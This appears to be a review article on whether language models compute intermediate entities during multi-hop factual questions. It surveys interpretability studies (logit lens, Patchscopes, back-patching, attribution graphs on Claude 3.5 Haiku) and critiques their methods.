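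Real names in the prompt raised six-hop accuracy to 36–71%, compared with 4–29% for made-up names and 2–6% from memory alone. The models may have used memory to fill in steps they couldn't follow in the text. But real names also make the shortcuts possible again. If the first and last entities of a chain come from the same country or period, a model can pick the most likely ending from the 17 chains without following any of them.

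The same models did badly on a task that looks just as simple. Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random network of 50–60 nodes and asked for any node exactly two steps from a given one. The models named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess would be right about one time in seven. Each entity in a chain leads to only one other, whereas each node in this network has three neighbours on average, and the model must also check that the node it names isn't directly connected to the starting node. The answer therefore depends on several links at once, so a score of 100% on chains doesn't mean that a model can trace connections in general.

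In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found failures on what may be the easiest two-hop question used so far. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time. The whole prompt has seven sentences and about 100 tokens.

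Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1–2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were transformers, and the others used designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. When the prompt contained no unrelated text, all the models except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Changing the wording, or using facts about cities or colleges instead of years, made no real difference. Every model could retrieve a birth year stated directly in the prompt, with at least 99% accuracy when there was no unrelated text.

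These results are compatible with the perfect scores of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron because the models were trained very differently. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining on web text, before any training on instructions or reasoning problems, and even the largest is small by current standards. Size and later training could each account for the difference. Allen-Zhu emphasizes the data and recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, citing earlier experiments in which a transformer with under 100 million parameters soon learned to follow links in its prompt almost perfectly after training on many examples of the task.

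The order of the sentences makes the failure more surprising. Ben's birth year appears before the model reads that Anna was born in the same year as Ben, so the model could associate the year with Anna at that point and need only one lookup to answer the question at the end. Training on web text alone doesn't seem to reliably produce either this method or two lookups at the end. The largest transformers reached 50%, but a model could get that score without either method by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two.

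## Do language models pass through the intermediate value when they answer?

Researchers have to read and change a language model's hidden states to find out whether it uses "John Lennon" as an intermediate value to reach the answer "Yoko Ono". Early studies of this kind, from 2024, found signs of step-by-step computation for some kinds of question but few for others.

### First measurements on LLaMA-2

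In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested each hop separately by making a change and checking whether it had the expected effect. The same five researchers later built SOCRATES, the dataset that excludes common shortcuts.

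For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of "Stevie", the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should have a higher log probability with the original wording. This would happen half the time by chance.

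For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the score of "Stevie" fastest. If the model uses the singer to find the mother, its output should move closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness as

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

where p₂ and p₁ are the next-token probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts. H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. Here too chance is 50%, and a randomly initialised model scored about that.

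The table gives the share of prompts with the expected effect, at the best layer for each model.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop became more reliable in larger models, but the second did not. In the 7B model, the first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in 46% of prompts when the researchers changed the song, and in 38% when they changed the relation. Yang and colleagues compare these rates with 25%, the chance that two coin flips both land heads. But two unrelated effects with rates of 71% and 64% would occur together in about 45% of prompts, so the 46% is little evidence that the hops are connected.

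The 71% also comes from the model's last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the next word. "Stevie" may be likely there because his name often follows the song's title. Changing the relation but keeping the song partly controls for this and gave a lower rate. Both tests count only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Neither test requires the model to answer correctly.

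The results vary widely between kinds of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds showed both effects in more than 64% of prompts. (The abstract gives the figure as 80%, but that was the threshold for each hop, which works out to 64% for both.) One of the strongest kinds asks for the national anthem of a country that the prompt describes indirectly. Countries were also the intermediate values that worked best in SOCRATES.

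### Running the layers again

Biran and colleagues studied where in the network each hop happens. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those a model could answer from a shortened prompt such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

Patchscopes reads a hidden state by inserting it into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung" followed by a phrase about the company. If the model then names John Lennon, the state is counted as encoding him. Unlike the logit lens, this method can recover full names. On correctly answered questions, it found the intermediate value at the end of "Imagine" in 46–75% of cases, usually in the early layers. The answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the original prompt.

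The intermediate value was nearly as easy to find when the model answered wrongly, with rates of 41–78%. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first hop often finishes too late, after the layers that store the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, which involves running a prompt, saving a hidden state from a later layer, and running the prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer in the same position. The layers in between then process it a second time, much as in a looped transformer.

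The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate value first became readable at the end of "Imagine", and the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected at each position.

| Model | Layers | First readable, correct answers | First readable, wrong answers | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
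| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The delay is clear in LLaMA 3 8B. But in two of the six models, the intermediate value appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so the delay can't explain all the failures.

The repair rates of 32–66% are also generous, because a question counted as repaired if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and the researchers found which ones worked by checking the answers. Some repairs may be luck, and inserting unrelated states at the same pairs of layers would show how many. Biran and colleagues describe back-patching as a method of analysis and say it isn't yet a practical way to get better answers.

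The successful pairs suggest two different problems. At "Imagine", patches worked best when they came from fairly low layers, which probably gave the model more time to finish the first hop. At the last token, the best patches moved states from upper layers to lower ones, which gave the second hop access to facts stored in the lower layers. One would expect the second pattern if the upper layers of language models, like those of small transformers, lack some of the facts that the lower layers hold.

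Pan and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that models also often fail because late layers promote the intermediate value so strongly that it outweighs the correct answer. In the running example, the model would answer "John Lennon".

### Right answers with and without a trace

Khandelwal and Pavlick asked whether models solve different kinds of task in the same way. They used 18 two-step tasks, including finding a word's antonym and translating it, finding the capital of a landmark's country, finding the birth year of a film's director, and adding 10 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and named neither step, so the wording didn't steer the model towards an intermediate value.

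Larger models did better. On four of the tasks, Llama 3's compositionality gap fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, though it didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

They examined the 3-billion-parameter model most closely, on the 12 tasks where it answered at least ten questions correctly and could also do each step separately. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the positions from the input to the end of the prompt and computed

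signal = 1 / rank

for the input, the intermediate value and the answer. A token at the top of the list scores 1, the second scores 0.5 and the tenth scores 0.1. Averaged over all correct answers, the input peaked first, then the intermediate value, then the answer.

How clearly the intermediate value appeared varied widely between tasks. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the antonym "authentic" showed up clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. Even similar tasks could differ, such as adding 10 then doubling and adding 100 then doubling.

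Khandelwal and Pavlick then scored each question by the highest signal its intermediate value reached in any layer. The scores had two peaks, with 82% of questions either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all the antonym-and-Spanish questions were in the high group and nearly all the film questions were in the low one, while the questions about adding 100 and doubling were spread more evenly.

The scale probably exaggerates this split. A score of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and a score below 0.1 means eleventh or lower, so only ranks three to ten lie in between. A value that moved gradually up a list of many thousands of tokens would pass through those ranks quickly. The peaks are good evidence that some intermediate values are readable and others aren't, but weaker evidence for two distinct mechanisms.

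A readable intermediate value did not reliably predict high accuracy on a task. Across tasks, the average strength of its signal accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy in a linear fit (r² = 0.22). The signal looked weaker on wrong answers overall, but that difference largely disappeared when the researchers examined each task separately.

The arrangement of the embeddings was a much better predictor of how strong the trace of the intermediate value was. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed shift that takes the embedding of the input to the answer's vector in the output layer. They fitted it on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace, with an r² of 0.65. Four other models gave similar results. This is what one would expect if a model sometimes approximates the answer in one step, without looking up the director.

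The correlation doesn't show that the model uses the shift. It rests on 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. A shift can also fit well just because the answers are similar. Directors' birth years, for example, fall in a fairly narrow range, so a vector that points towards numbers of that kind will be close to most of the answers without identifying any director. Reading the hidden states with a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens lowered r² to 0.30.

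### Is "direct" really direct?

Khandelwal and Pavlick call the processing direct when they find no trace of the intermediate value. Processing in the film task may be direct, but the logit lens can also miss a director such as Martin Scorsese if the model isn't about to write his name. An antonym like "authentic" is an ordinary word and much easier to detect.

The antonym task raises the opposite doubt, because "authentic" is also the English equivalent of the answer, "auténtico". If the model represents the answer's meaning before choosing a language, the logit lens could show "authentic" before "auténtico" even if the model has already found the answer and only has to write it in Spanish. The same order would appear if the model used "authentic" as an intermediate value.

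Khandelwal and Pavlick used cross-query patching between tasks that share a first step to test whether the intermediate values affect the answer. For example, one task maps "philosophical" to "practical" and then to the German "praktisch". If the intermediate value affects the answer, patching a state from that run into a Spanish run for "bogus" should make the model give the Spanish word for "practical".

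On the antonym tasks, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 on average, while the score of the answer implied by the new intermediate value rose by only 0.20. The score of the source run's answer, here "praktisch", rose by 0.24. So the inserted state carried a usable intermediate value in some cases, but it also carried the source's answer or the instruction to translate into German. Much of the effect was probably just disruption. The effects were smaller on questions about a product's company.

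Patching generally had less effect on questions without a readable trace, which supports the distinction between the two groups. But the researchers inserted every state at layer 18, at a token about 71% of the way through the question, because intermediate values typically peaked around there in the step-by-step cases. If the model stores the value elsewhere in the other cases, the test would miss it.

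The control also can't test the film task, the clearest example of direct processing, because it needs two tasks with the same first step and no other task in the set starts by finding a film's director. A fairer test would search all layers and positions in the film task, using a second question such as the director's nationality. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to say that the film task shows no readable trace of the director than to call it direct.

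### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found both routes in a single answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gives Austin a probability of 98%.

They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a more readable approximation. This replacement model has 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. It keeps the original model's attention patterns for the prompt and adds correction terms wherever its output differs from the original's. They then traced which features strengthen which others and drew the result as an attribution graph.

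In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate several features for Texas. Each responds to a different Texas-related context, but none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score for Austin. The graph also contains a link from the Dallas features to Austin that bypasses the Texas features.

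The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals, such as Albany and Sacramento. They then suppressed the Texas features and inserted features from similar prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

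| City in the other prompt | Inserted features | New answer | Probability | Strength of inserted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

This is strong evidence that an intermediate value such as Texas can control the answer, because the model has presumably seen few sentences that connect Dallas to the capital of the Byzantine Empire.

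However, all the prompts ask for a capital, so the inserted features could already have pointed to Sacramento. The researchers guarded against this by choosing features that respond to California in general. A stricter test would insert these features into a prompt with a different second step, such as one that asks for the state's governor.

The interventions were also stronger than a simple replacement, because the researchers set the Texas features to minus twice their normal value rather than to zero. This could lower Austin's score enough to cancel the effect of the direct link from Dallas too. The swap therefore shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much the direct link normally contributes.

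It is also unclear what the direct link represents. It could be a memorised answer, since web pages about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin. Dallas could also make Texan words more likely in general, including "Houston" as well as "Austin", which would help with this question even if the model had not memorised the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they leave out how the model computes where to attend, a gap identified in a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

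### When the answer appears first

Results on questions with more steps fit the step-by-step account less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with real-world questions of up to four hops that the models answered correctly. If a model works through the hops in order, each intermediate value should become readable before the values that depend on it.

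On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B passed through the intermediate value. That value first became readable at the subject around layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token around layer 10.1. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate value at layer 5.6. At the last token alone, the answer appeared first, followed by the third, second and first intermediate values.

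Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They tested this by adding noise to the subject's embedding and copying individual hidden states from the noisy run into the normal one. They conclude that early recall of the answer at the last token influences the model's final output, especially in the weaker model and on longer questions.

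An answer can appear early even if the model hasn't yet solved the question. If many four-hop questions end in a well-known country or language, Patchscopes could still produce the right answer from an early state that contains little more than the answer's type. Later layers might then confirm the guess step by step. The noise test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show what a state contains.

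Even in some two-hop results, the model may have reached the answer another way. In Biran and colleagues' data for LLaMA 3 70B, the answer became readable at the last token around layer 31 on average, while the intermediate value didn't appear there until about layer 35. The intermediate value had already appeared at the subject around layer 27, so the model may have passed on something about the intermediate entity other than its identity. The averages for the answer and the intermediate value also come from different sets of questions, because Patchscopes didn't find both for every question.

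Deleting or changing a stored fact gives a more direct test. If a model always identified Lennon first, it could no longer answer the question about "Imagine" after losing the fact that he performed it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the first fact. Pan and colleagues describe a similar finding by Ju and colleagues (2024), who changed single facts in language models. The answers to two-hop questions sometimes didn't change to match, and the researchers traced these failures to neurons that link the first entity directly to the last.

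### Changing one concept or two

If both routes contribute to an answer, changing both the starting point and the intermediate value should work better than changing the starting point alone. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports such an experiment on models that process images and text. The model receives an image of a national flag and must answer a question about the country's capital, such as which administrative division contains it. The country is the starting point and the capital is the intermediate value.

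The researchers tested 40 such cases. Replacing only the parts of the hidden state related to the country could redirect the final answer. Replacing the parts related to the capital as well gave them better control over the answer.

The first result is consistent with either route, since changing the country should change the answer whether or not the model looks up the capital. The second suggests that information about the capital has its own effect, which changing the country doesn't completely overwrite. But the second intervention also changes more of the hidden state, and that alone might make it more effective. Changing the capital but not the country would be more informative.

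*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) restored each of GPT-2 Large's 720 attention heads and 36 feed-forward layers in turn and measured how much each one helped the model recover the intermediate value and the final answer. However, it tested the intermediate value on the one-hop question, so the results don't show whether the model computes that value when it answers the two-hop question. A component that helps to produce "John Lennon" when the prompt asks for the performer may do something else when the prompt asks for the performer's spouse.

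### How often do both routes contribute?

None of these studies reports the percentage of answers in which both routes operate. Lindsey and colleagues come closest: they found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined and call this "the rule, not the exception". But their examples cover many kinds of behaviour besides two-hop questions, and all come from the minority of prompts that their method could explain.

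The two peaks in Khandelwal and Pavlick's data don't establish that models normally use one route or the other rather than a mixture, because the score measures only whether the intermediate value is readable. A prompt like the one about Dallas could get a high score for "Texas" even if a direct link supplied half of the support for Austin.

Most patching tests would also miss a mixture of routes, because they record only whether the answer changes. The hidden state is a running sum, so two routes can support the same answer at once. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin's score and the direct link adds 4. If a researcher replaces Texas with California at normal strength, Sacramento gets the 3 points, but Austin keeps its 4 and remains the answer. The test then suggests that the model doesn't use the intermediate value. If the two contributions were reversed, the answer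 would change to Sacramento and the researcher would miss the direct link.

To measure how much each route contributes, researchers would have to record the scores of both answers on a large, unselected set of questions. They would change only the intermediate value, then only the starting entity while holding the intermediate value fixed, and compare the effects. The Dallas example shows that both routes can support one answer, and the Claude graphs suggest that this is common, at least for familiar facts. The direct route is probably weaker for rarer facts, because the model has fewer chances during training to link the starting entity to the answer.
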